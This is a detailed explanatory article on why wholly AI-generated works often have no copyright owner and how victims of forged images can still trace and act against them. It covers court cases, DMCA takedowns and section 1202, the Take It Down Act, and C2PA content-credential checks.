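# Provenance of freely reusable AI outputs and the tracing of harmful content

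## What ownerless AI output is and what tracing it involves

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce text, images, sound, video and software code in response to typed instructions, or prompts. In most countries, copyright, the legal right to control how a creative work is copied, belongs to a human author. When a system creates all or nearly all of a work, often no one holds that right, and anyone may copy, change and repost the work. Ownerless output means AI-generated content, or the AI-generated part of a larger work, in which no one holds copyright.

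Most ownerless AI output does no harm. Some people, though, use AI to forge photographs, clone voices and make sexual images of others without their consent. Free copying could make it harder for victims to trace such items to their source, since each copy is another chance for identifying marks to be lost. But ownership may turn out to matter little for tracing. The answer depends partly on which AI output has no owner, and that varies more than the popular version of the rule suggests.

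### The human-authorship rule in the United States

The leading American case concerns "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by an AI system that computer scientist Stephen Thaler built and named the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he applied to register a copyright in the picture, listing the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

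The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so the judges inferred its meaning from the surrounding provisions. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. The copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and spouses and children can inherit an interest in it. A transfer requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners. The judges conceded that no single provision settles the matter. For example, married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright, even though the law barred them from owning it. But the judges concluded that, taken together, the provisions make sense only if an author is human. The Copyright Office had also applied a human-authorship rule since 1973, and the judges inferred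 that Congress adopted this rule when it used the word "author" in the Act.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but by then he had forfeited the point, so the court did not consider it. The judges also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no precedent of its own. The government had told the justices that the case raised no broader question about works that people make using AI.

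### How much a person must add

Few people work as Thaler did. A typical user writes a prompt, rejects the result, tries again and perhaps edits the output, and it is difficult to decide when that amounts to authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that copyright does not extend to material that AI generates entirely, or where a person has too little control over the expression. A person who uses AI as an aid keeps copyright in whatever they expressed themselves, even if it appears beside generated material. The Office also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control. A tool that followed instructions much more closely could therefore change the answer without any change in the statute.

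Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, gives the technical reasoning behind that view. An image generator commonly starts from random noise and refines it step by step into something that fits the prompt. The same prompt yields a different picture from a different random start, so the user influences the picture without determining how it looks. Elmahjub, a law professor, concludes that raw output belongs in the public domain, free for anyone to use, and that anyone who wants exclusive rights over it must justify them. One objection is that photographers also leave much to light and chance, and American courts have protected photographs since 1884. The disagreement is over whether an author must decide how the finished work looks, or need only start the process and choose the result.

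That is the issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, now before a federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that more than 600 prompts must satisfy the originality requirement and that an AI tool is no different from a camera. The U.S. Copyright Office argues in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite from a set of results, and that neither the choosing nor the effort made him the author of the image. He then altered the image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Office offered to register those alterations if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he declined.

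The court must decide whether the Office acted lawfully in refusing to register the whole picture. It may say how far prompting and selection can make someone an author, or it could rule for the Office on the narrower ground that Allen would not limit his claim. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still pending on 7 July, and no report of a ruling seems to have appeared since.

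The number of protected AI-assisted works keeps growing. The Office had registered hundreds of works with AI-generated material by January 2025, and in its Allen brief a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI. Some of these works are only partly protected. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images, the Office kept the registration for the text and arrangement but cancelled it for the images. A reader cannot tell from the pages which parts are protected.

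### Germany and the United Kingdom

German courts reach a similar result under European Union law, which requires a work to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a ruling of 13 February by Munich's local court, concerned three logos that the plaintiff had generated with AI for his website and an acquaintance had copied onto his own. The plaintiff had typed two lines for one logo, and had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt for another. For the third, a handshake with a ringing bell, he had chosen from four suggestions and then asked for a series of changes, such as making one hand more feminine.

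The court dismissed the claim on all three. It accepted that prompting can in principle produce a protected work, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so much that the whole counts as the person's own creation. Time, money and diligence do not count. The judge compared the long prompt to a written order to a human designer, because it left most design decisions open ("deep navy (#003366) and others if you deem them a good fit"). The ruling has modest authority, since it comes from the lowest level of court and the judge suspected that the two men were litigating partly out of academic interest, but it shows how a detailed prompt can fail to secure copyright. Some Chinese courts, by contrast, have recognised copyright in images that users generated by prompting.

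British law is unusual in protecting works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for producing such a work as its author. With generative AI, that will usually be whoever typed the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. In March 2026 the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed to remove this protection unless evidence of its value emerged, and to keep copyright for AI-assisted works. Most people who answered that part of its consultation wanted the same. The protection remains in force until Parliament amends the Act, so a picture generated entirely by AI can have a copyright owner in the UK but not in the US.

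### "AI has no copyright"

Social media users often ignore these distinctions. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) describes a reply that he increasingly sees under popular AI videos and songs: "I am going to copy your work because it has no copyright". One target was a viral video by an artist who posts as Antrofrog. Guadamuz, a legal scholar, thinks the slogan overstates the law. He would bet that many of the characters in such videos qualify for protection, because artists drew them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them. He also points out that the best-known cases behind the slogan are all American. Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code, so he argues that if the slogan were right, a large share of what the very profitable software industry produces would be free to take.

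The software argument is better evidence of what is at stake than of what the law is, since courts sometimes accept expensive results. His point about the characters is stronger. Nobody can tell from a finished video how much of it a person drew, so people who copy AI content because "it has no copyright" are usually guessing. Their belief matters about as much as the law for tracing, because the copies spread whether or not the belief is correct.

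Users often believe they own their output because the terms of service say so. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, commonly assign to the user whatever right, title and interest they hold in the output, "if any", as OpenAI did in its terms of December 2024. But an assignment can only transfer a right that already exists. The district court used the same reasoning to reject Thaler's claim that he owned the picture as the machine's employer. The picture never qualified for copyright, so the machine had nothing to pass on to him. Such a clause gives the user only a promise that the provider will not claim the output, which the user cannot use to stop strangers from copying it.

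### From the item to the person who answers for it

Suppose someone posts a photograph of rats in a restaurant kitchen, and the woman who runs the restaurant knows the scene never happened. To hold someone accountable for the image, she has to establish four links: from the image to the tool, from the tool to an account, from the account to a person, and from the person to legal responsibility.

To identify the tool, she needs a trace that only that tool leaves. The file may carry a manifest, a signed record of its source and edits that software attaches under an industry standard called C2PA. The picture may contain a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a matching detector can read. Or the provider may have stored a fingerprint, a short code computed from each image it generates, and can check whether her copy matches. If all of these are missing, she can use a classifier, a program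 that guesses from style or texture whether AI made the picture. The guess can be wrong, and it does not identify the tool.

A popular tool has millions of users, so its name narrows the search very little. The provider's records show which account requested the picture if the provider logged who requested which image and when, and kept the log. Some watermarks carry a payload, a piece of information that may include an identifier pointing to the log entry. Even then, the provider must release the entry, voluntarily or under a court order. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, in which case the provider has no log and the person usually can't be traced without other evidence.

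Finding the account may not identify the person who used it. Email addresses, payment cards, telephone numbers and network addresses vary in how reliably they identify someone, and a throwaway email address may identify nobody. Even a verified name shows only who opened the account. Colleagues share logins and thieves steal passwords, so the restaurateur may need evidence of who was using the account, such as data from a seized device or a witness's account of events. Someone other than the person who generated the picture may have posted it, and finding them requires a separate search starting from the social media account.

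The last link is legal. She needs a rule that the person broke and proof of everything that rule requires. For the rat picture, she would probably have to prove that it was false, that this person published it and that it hurt her business, and under some laws that the person knew it was false or did not care. Several parties can be liable for the same item. The UK Government, for example, considers that when AI output infringes copyright, the user, the provider and anyone who deals in the copy afterwards may all be liable, depending on the circumstances. To claim against the provider, she might need only the name of the tool and a suitable legal rule, not the identity of the account holder.

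Each added link makes such a chain less reliable. If each of the four links independently held 80% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The same example shows how provenance, traceability and accountability differ, though people often use the words interchangeably. If the file's manifest lists the image generator and an edit made the next morning, the restaurateur has provenance: information about where the picture came from and how it changed. If the provider's logs and a payment record then lead her to a rival across the street, she has traceability. Accountability comes when a court orders the rival to pay. If the provider has deleted its logs, she may have provenance but be unable to trace the picture to him. She can still hold him accountable without a technical trace if he boasts about the picture to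 a customer who is willing to testify.

### Whether responsibility needs an owner

The worry that nobody will be accountable for ownerless AI output rests on a reasonable idea of what owners do. Owners who want credit or payment put their names on their work, object when someone removes them (removing copyright information can itself be unlawful), and keep records of licences. Registration adds a public entry, for which the U.S. Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the author and disclaim any substantial part the author did not make. Without an owner, nobody has a commercial reason to do any of this. People can lawfully copy and repost the output, and no licence links each person who reposts it to the person they copied it from.

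Liability for fraud, defamation or harassment depends on what a person did, not on who owns the content involved. A forger is responsible for a forged photograph whether or not copyright protects it. Likewise, deployers, the people or bodies that use an AI system to make or publish content, can be responsible for harmful output that nobody owns.

The copyright cases support the second view, since they show that an item can be ownerless and entirely traceable. In Munich the plaintiff filed his prompts as exhibits, step by step, and nobody disputed that he had generated the logos, but the court held that no one owned them. Allen's picture is among the best-documented AI images, and in the Office's view most of it has no owner. Both men wanted people to know who made the pictures, so the two cases are weak evidence about how the rule affects people who would rather hide, such as forgers.

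An output can also have an owner whose identity is unknown. In Britain, section 9(3) would probably make the person who anonymously prompted the rat picture its author, but that would not help the restaurateur identify them. Copyright arises without registration in both Britain and the United States, so there is no complete register of owners to search, and a forger would be unlikely to register.

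The worry therefore seems mistaken about the law of responsibility, but it still applies to evidence and tools. Without an owner, the remedies that only an owner can use are unavailable, and free copying may deprive an investigator of the marks and records on which the first two links rely. The extent of that loss depends on how often ordinary reposting destroys the marks and on whether people with no rights to protect mark their output at all.

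## Which legal tools are lost when no one owns the content

Copyright gives its holder a claim against everyone who copies a work, including people the holder has never dealt with. In the United States it is also one of the few claims that websites have to take seriously, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from most lawsuits over what their users post but not from intellectual property claims. A site that ignores a complaint about a defamatory picture usually faces no liability, but it may have to pay damages if it ignores a copyright complaint. The copyright complaint is not available when no one owns the picture.

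### Takedown notices, subpoenas and lawsuits

The usual form of that complaint is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law on digital copying. Section 512 frees a website from damages for infringing material its users post if it promptly removes the material when the copyright owner complains. The owner or an agent can complain without going to court by signing a notice that identifies the original work, points to the copy, and declares under penalty of perjury that the sender has authority to act for the owner. The user who posted the copy can object, and the site can then restore it unless the owner sues within about two weeks.

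Nobody can truthfully declare in a copyright takedown notice that they own the rights to an ownerless image or act for someone who does. Sites often process notices without checking ownership, so a false one might work. But a victim who knowingly misrepresents that the image infringes can owe damages to the user who posted it and to the site.

Section 512(h) also lets copyright owners identify an alleged infringer without first filing a lawsuit, by asking a court clerk for a subpoena that orders a service to name the person. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025) summarises a case in which the film company Capstone Studios used such a subpoena to seek the names of 29 subscribers of the internet provider Cox, whose network addresses had allegedly shared pirated copies of a film. One subscriber replied that he had downloaded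 nothing and that his Wi-Fi had been unsecured. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Capstone because Cox had only carried the traffic and stored nothing that it could take down. Copyright owners can still use these subpoenas against a site that hosts the copy. Someone who does not own the copyright in the image has to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to demand the name, which takes longer and costs more.

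An infringement suit also requires a valid copyright, and usually a registration if the work is American, but the claim itself is unusually easy. Bersh (2026) points out in *Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, that infringement is a strict-liability wrong, so the copier is liable even without knowing that the work was protected. An owner can therefore pursue the fifth person to repost a picture as easily as the first. Some owners do this as a business, searching the web for copies and demanding payment from whoever posted them, and the demands leave a record of who posted what. No one sends such demands over ownerless output, so this record is never created.

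### Licences and terms of use

A copyright licence is permission with conditions attached. Programmers who publish open-source code, for example, often require every later copy to include the licence, the author's name and the copyright notice. Even a copier who has never met the author has to comply, since copying without permission infringes copyright. If everyone complies, the author's name stays with the code however many times it is copied, so copyright makes a simple kind of provenance compulsory.

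A license condition can't be enforced through copyright when no one owns the content. If someone posts a wholly generated image with the line "free to share with credit," the line is only a request, and others can ignore it because they don't need permission to share the image.

The terms that come with AI tools work as contracts between the provider and the user, though they look like licences. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to present output as human-made when it was not. If a user does so, OpenAI can close the account or sue for breach. But if the user posts a generated picture with an honest caption, and a stranger saves it, crops out the caption and posts it as a photograph, the stranger has broken none of OpenAI's terms because they never agreed to them. If someone owned the copyright in the picture, they could take action against the stranger directly.

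The stranger did accept the social network's terms, which may ban deceptive media. Those terms allow the network to delete the post or close the account, but rarely oblige it to. The person in the picture is not a party to any of these agreements, so she can report a breach and hope the company acts.

### How copying breaks the link to the first publisher

In 2026, some people said they would take AI videos and songs "because it has no copyright". Guadamuz describes a video by Antrofrog in which a character uses an umbrella to fix various situations, to the tune of "Smooth Operator". Some viewers liked it until they learned that it was AI, and a small number then announced that they could "steal" the character and make it theirs. People said similar things about "That's All There Is To It", a song released under the name GAi. Guadamuz reports what people said they would do and does not count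 copies, so his examples are evidence of a motive for copying but give little indication of its scale.

Suppose one of these people does share the video. If she uses the platform's repost button, her followers see the original account and the platform stores the connection. If she instead saves the video and uploads it as her own, she creates a new file with a new date under her name, and the platform's records show that she uploaded it but not where she got it. When a third person copies the video from her page, an investigator tracing that copy has to go through two people, either of whom may have forgotten the source or may refuse to name it. Because she claimed the video as hers, the investigator also finds a wrong name where there might have been none, which is arguably worse.

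A claim of ownership can protect the trail back to a source, but it can also damage that trail by removing the first post. Antrofrog's original video is no longer up because someone claimed that one of its characters resembled theirs. An investigator would most want to see the original post, with its date, caption and account name. Any copies on other accounts would stay up until someone complained about them too.

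Antrofrog and GAi may not mind much. Guadamuz thinks that many AI artists care about engagement and not at all about copyright, and some publish their characters and tools for others to reuse. When a cartoon spreads without a link to the artist, the artist loses some credit. The loss is more serious for the victim of a forged photograph, who then doesn't know which account the search for its source should start from.

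### The ban on removing copyright information

One copyright rule comes close to protecting provenance directly. Section 1202 of the DMCA prohibits people from tampering with "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the licence terms on a work. If it covered manifests, it would give victims a way to punish people who strip them. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* contains the full text, and a civil claim under subsection (b) has four elements:

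1. The information is of a listed kind, and someone has conveyed it in connection with copies of a work.
2. The defendant intentionally removed or altered it, or distributed the information or the work knowing that someone else had done so.
3. The defendant had no authority from the copyright owner or the law.
4. The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" of a right under American copyright law.

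Suppose an AI tool generated the fake picture of rats in the restaurant kitchen entirely from a prompt and attached a manifest recording the tool's name, the date and one later edit. A man downloads the file, runs a program that removes the manifest, and posts the picture as a news photograph.

He plainly removed something on purpose, but the list may not cover it. The list includes the title and other information identifying the work, the names of the author and the copyright owner, the terms of use, and numbers or links referring to any of these. A photographer's name in a signed manifest would fit easily. But the rat picture has no human author or owner to name, and after *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a machine cannot be the author. The restaurateur would have to argue that the manifest is "other information identifying the work", which is possible. The definition also excludes personal information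 about "a user of a work". If a court treated the person who typed the prompt as the picture's user, that could rule out an account identifier, the detail that would help her most. No court appears to have decided the point.

The claim fails on authority and on infringement. The picture has no owner whose permission the man needed, and copyright law leaves him free to copy and alter it. More importantly, removing the manifest cannot help anyone infringe, because no use of the picture is an infringement. The victim has been injured, but section 1202 does not address that kind of injury.

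The debate over fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, does not get around this problem. Courts disagree about whether a defendant whose own copying was fair use can still facilitate an infringement by stripping the copyright information. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case about AI training, a federal judge in California said no, since there was no infringement to facilitate. A New Jersey court had gone the other way in 2015, and Bersh sides with it. She argues that a teacher may lawfully copy a textbook chapter for a class, but if the copies lack the copyright notice, a student may later sell one without realising that the sale infringes. This is a good argument about textbooks, but it depends on some later use that the owner could forbid, and an ownerless picture has no such use.

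Two other features of the section help victims less than they appear to. Bersh notes that it does not expressly require the work to be copyrightable, and the U.S. Code allows "any person injured by a violation" to sue, which could include someone who is neither author nor owner. The restaurateur might therefore have standing to sue, but she would still have to prove a violation, including the required link to infringement.

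Even owners often fail to prove that link. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software had stripped the metadata from their pictures of houses for sale. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that a "general possibility" of later infringement was not enough. It looked for evidence such as a past pattern of conduct that would have put the company on notice. Social networks that automatically strip metadata from every upload could make a similar defence, even when the pictures are copyrighted.

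The result can change if part of the picture is protected, for example if a forger altered a news agency's photograph or a video contains a character that an artist drew by hand. Stripping the credit could then conceal an infringement of that part. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. Bersh describes a case about slot-machine artwork in which a jury counted 696 violations, so even the minimum came to $1.74 million. The artist or agency would be the natural claimant, but would have no obligation to sue on behalf of the person the picture harmed.

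Section 1202 also deals poorly with people who claim ownerless output as their own. Subsection (a) prohibits false copyright information, which might include a made-up author's name. But the person must also intend to aid or conceal infringement, so the ban probably doesn't cover someone who signs a generated picture that anyone may copy. European Union law has a similar ban on removing rights information, but it covers only information that rightholders provide, so it excludes ownerless output even more clearly.

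### What *Doe v. GitHub* decided

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit issued its most important ruling on section 1202 and AI. The claimants were programmers who had published code on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, under licences that required attribution. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex are coding assistants trained on billions of lines of public code, including the claimants'. The programmers alleged that the assistants sometimes reproduced their work almost verbatim, without the names, notices and licence terms that accompanied it.

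The district court had dismissed the claim, holding that section 1202 applies only to identical copies. Other courts had required only similarity, and Bersh explains that the Ninth Circuit took the appeal to resolve that split. Miller (2026) wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* for a three-judge panel. The judges accepted that the programmers could bring the case, since they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but upheld the dismissal. They reasoned that the assistants "create new works that never contained that information" rather than removing it from an existing copy.

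*Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), quotes the resulting test. Claimants must allege that the defendant removed or altered the information "from copies of existing protected works", and cannot rely only on its absence from a similar or derivative work. CCIA had filed a brief supporting GitHub, but it concedes that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. Similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also supported the winners. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, its writer Mullin (2026) described the programmers' theory as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

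The ruling means that in the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters, section 1202 does not require a provider to attach any credit to new output merely because it resembles an earlier work. Any duty to attach provenance to AI content will have to come from somewhere else. The word "protected" in the test also makes it harder to use the section for an ownerless image. But the programmers' code was copyrighted, so the judges did not have to consider works without an owner, and a later court could treat the word as a passing description.

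The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves several questions open. The programmers also had an "input" theory, that the companies violated section 1202 when they used the code rather than when the assistants produced it. The judges declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Two contract claims were still part of the case, and other appeals courts need not follow the ruling. Someone who strips the manifest from an existing file of a copyrighted photograph is about as exposed as before, since that is removal in the most ordinary sense. A court's view of a screenshot is harder to predict, because a screenshot reproduces the picture in a file that never had a manifest. If no one owns the picture, a section 1202 claim fails either way because there is no link to infringement, which is one reason some legislators have proposed banning tampering with provenance data outright.

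### Claims that need no owner

Criminal laws against fraud, blackmail and harassment apply whether or not anyone owns the content. The police can obtain warrants for account records, whereas a private victim has to persuade a judge in a civil case to order their disclosure. But it is hard to get the police to take an interest, since a single fake picture of a restaurant kitchen is unlikely to be a priority.

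Defamation suits don't depend on ownership either, but in the United States the victim usually has to find the person who made the false claim. In many countries anyone who repeats a false and damaging claim can be liable for it. Section 230, however, protects the users of websites as well as the companies that run them, and American courts have usually read it to cover individuals who pass on what someone else created. The restaurateur may have no claim against the hundred people who reposted the rat picture, even if she knows all their names. She has to find whoever made it, and each save and re-upload puts another account between her and that person. If the picture had been under copyright, its owner could have sued any of the hundred.

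Privacy and likeness claims belong to the person depicted. Many American states let people sue over commercial use of their name or face, and Tennessee extended its law in 2024 to protect voices against AI imitation. Some states also recognise a claim for publicity that puts a person in a false light. Section 230 does not protect a website from a likeness claim if the right counts as intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether state likeness laws qualify, so a victim's chance of forcing a site to act can depend on where she sues.

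Without copyright, removal tends to vary more by place and by site. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept notices about any illegal content, even if the sender owns no rights in it. Elsewhere, much depends on the site's own policy. When a government asks GitHub to remove something that breaks local law but not GitHub's terms, the company publishes the request and blocks the content only where the law requires, so it remains available in other places. A copyright notice normally takes the material down everywhere.

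### The Take It Down Act

In 2025 the United States Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which gives people depicted in intimate images a removal process much like copyright takedown. The Act also makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and that the publication either caused harm or was meant to. They must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Because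 the offence is publishing, someone who reposts the image can be guilty as well as its maker. Section 230 is no defence to a federal prosecution, and prosecutors have already brought cases under the Act.

The other part covers websites and apps that mainly carry user content. Since May 2026 they have had to provide a way for the person depicted, or someone acting for them, to request removal. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of the sender's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows of. The sender does not need to hold a copyright or know who posted the image. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforces the duty, so a victim whose request is ignored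 can complain to it but cannot sue the platform under the Act.

Critics say people could easily abuse the Take It Down Act. Under the DMCA, the user who posted the material can object to its removal, and a sender who lies about infringement may have to pay damages. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith, so a cautious platform has a strong reason to remove material before checking whether the request is valid. This criticism is much stronger for satire and journalism than for the ordinary case of a fake nude of a private person, which nobody has a good reason to keep online.

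The Act is also narrow. It does not cover the rat picture, a cloned voice, or a forged video of a politician accepting a bribe. Crude or cartoonish fakes may fall outside it because a reasonable person could tell them from the real thing. A defendant might argue that a visible "AI-generated" label takes a realistic image outside the definition. The Act requires platforms to remove content but not to preserve the file or the uploader's details, so the victim's quickest remedy may also destroy evidence.

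### The same fake image with and without an owner

Suppose a man wants to humiliate a former colleague, a teacher called Dana, with a fake nude. If he paints the body himself and uses AI only to smooth the skin, he probably owns the copyright in what he painted. If he types a prompt into an image generator instead, no one owns the resulting image under American law. In both cases he posts the image from an anonymous account, and strangers save it and post it elsewhere. The table shows who can use each legal tool.

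| Tool | The forger owns the image | No one owns the image |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright takedown notice | The forger | No one |
| Infringement suit against people who repost it | The forger | No one |
| Section 1202 claim over stripped information | The forger, in the main | No one, since nothing infringes |
| Take It Down Act removal request | Dana | Dana |
| Report to the police | Dana | Dana |
| Defamation, privacy or likeness suit | Dana, once she has a defendant | Dana, once she has a defendant |

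Dana has the same options in both columns. Copyright in the fake would belong to the man who made it, and he wants it to spread. His copyright could even hurt her slightly. If a newspaper printed a blurred version in a story about what he did, he could threaten the paper with an infringement claim, although fair use would probably defeat the claim.

Dana can use copyright herself only through the picture that the forger started from. If he altered a selfie she took, she owns the copyright in the selfie, and a fake that keeps her face and pose from it reproduces her work. She can then send a takedown notice, as victims of leaked photographs have long done with their selfies. This works in both columns, because the right comes from her photograph. It also weakens the forger's position, since copyright does not protect any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. But if a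 friend or a school photographer took the picture, they own the copyright, and Dana needs their help. If the generator produced her likeness without copying any particular photograph, she may have no copyright claim.

The forger's ownership of the copyright would probably not help his victim find him. To use that right, he would have to send a takedown notice that includes his contact details, which a man hiding from the police is unlikely to do.

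Dana's best first step is therefore the Take It Down request, which, unlike her lawsuits, does not require his name. For a prosecution, the police will need to find out who he is. Before she sends the request, she should save the original file as the site serves it, along with its web address and the account name, because the copy being deleted may be the only one that still carries a manifest or a watermark.

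## Reading the signed metadata

Once the restaurateur has saved the rat picture as the website served it, she should look for a manifest. The check is free, takes a few minutes and may identify the tool. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the standard for manifests, which it calls Content Credentials in public. The standard applies regardless of copyright, so in principle software can sign a generated picture that nobody owns as easily as a news photograph.

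### How software builds a manifest

An image generator that supports the standard writes the manifest as it saves the file. It begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* gives examples: the camera or program that made the file, the place and time, the edits, and descriptions such as "Digital capture sampled from real life" or "Edited using Generative AI". For the rat picture, the generator would record its name, the time, and that AI made the image.

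One assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding, ties the manifest to this particular picture. The generator feeds the file's bytes into a hash function, which turns any input into a short code, and records the code. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and there is no practical way to make a second picture with the same code. The calculation has to skip the bytes that hold the manifest, and the standard lets software skip some other bytes.

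The generator then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it. The company signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the claim since. The keys do not reveal who holds them, so the manifest also includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder's identity. Secure websites use the same technology (C2PA, 2025). In January 2024 the coalition added an official trust list, which lets a checker tell recognised signers from unknown ones.

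If the forger crops the picture in Photoshop, Photoshop can read the existing manifest and write a new one that covers both the original creation and the crop. The earlier manifest becomes an "ingredient" of the new one. This works only if every program that handles the file supports the standard. Epstein explains in *C2PA and media authentication* that each program creates a new file, and a single program that ignores the manifest breaks the chain permanently. Epstein is a former police detective who now works for a company that sells forensic software.

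### Running the check

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends Verify, a free web page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community that Adobe founded to promote the standard. Google announced in May 2026 that its own verification tools would look for C2PA data. If Dana, the teacher with the fake nude, does not want to upload the image to a website, an expert can run the initiative's open-source code on a private computer. All of these checks need the saved file, not a screenshot.

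The checker recalculates the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones, then tests the signature with the public key. It looks for the signer's certificate on the trust list and checks whether the certificate has expired. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, but the standard does not require this. The checker then reports one of four results.

| Result | What it means | What the restaurateur can infer |
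|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The hashes and signature match, and the signer is on the trust list | A recognised product made these statements about this exact file |
| Valid, but signer not on the list | The hashes and signature match, but C2PA does not vouch for the signer | The signer could be an honest company, or a forger with a home-made certificate |
| Invalid | Something does not match, or the certificate has expired | She has a lead, but needs to know which test failed |
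| None found | The file has no manifest | Almost nothing |

An invalid result often comes from routine processing rather than tampering. Many websites send their images through delivery networks that compress each picture again to save bandwidth. The picture looks the same, but its bytes have changed, so the hash no longer matches. In that case the manifest still lists the tool, and the restaurateur can ask the provider whether it generated the picture. The manifest alone is not enough evidence, since someone could have copied it from another file.

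An unrecognised signer is also ambiguous. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, counts files with such signers separately from outright failures in its website surveys, because the signers often include honest companies.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves only that the holder of a particular key made certain statements about a particular file. C2PA's guiding principles deliberately limit validation to whether assertions are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering".

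That still helps the restaurateur a lot. If the checker reports a trusted signature from OpenAI and an assertion that AI generated the image, she has the first of her four links, from the image to the tool. She can also show the manifest to customers and to the site that hosts the picture.

The manifest probably won't tell the restaurateur who typed the prompt. Under the current rules the tool signs the manifest, and IPTC (2026), the news-standards council, describes the core standard as covering how a file was made and what happened to it. People and organisations can add their names through a separate identity assertion, which needs a second certificate that costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. News publishers have a reason to buy one, but someone forging pictures of a rival's kitchen does not, so the restaurateur will have to ask the provider which account requested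 the image. The creation time in the manifest can help the provider find the log entry.

A signature also doesn't show that the scene is real. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that displays a generated picture, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Someone could also stage a scene, for example by releasing rats in a kitchen and photographing them.

A valid manifest may also omit part of the file's history. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers who strip a manifest and attach another with different assertions. A valid manifest can also contradict a watermark in the same file. A missing ingredient is not a sign of guilt, however, because honest publishers remove history too. IPTC advises newsrooms to remove all earlier C2PA data before publication and sign a new manifest containing only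 details they are willing to vouch for. This protects photographers and sources whose location or identity the old records might expose.

Readers tend to take a provenance label as a mark of quality. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Britain and Norway six previews of news articles, with or without a provenance label on the image. The label made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This effect helps honest newsrooms, but it also makes a valid signature valuable to forgers.

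### How forgers can get a valid signature

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III in August 2025, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*. The photographer Adam Horshack then showed how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, and by early 2026 it had not restored the service.

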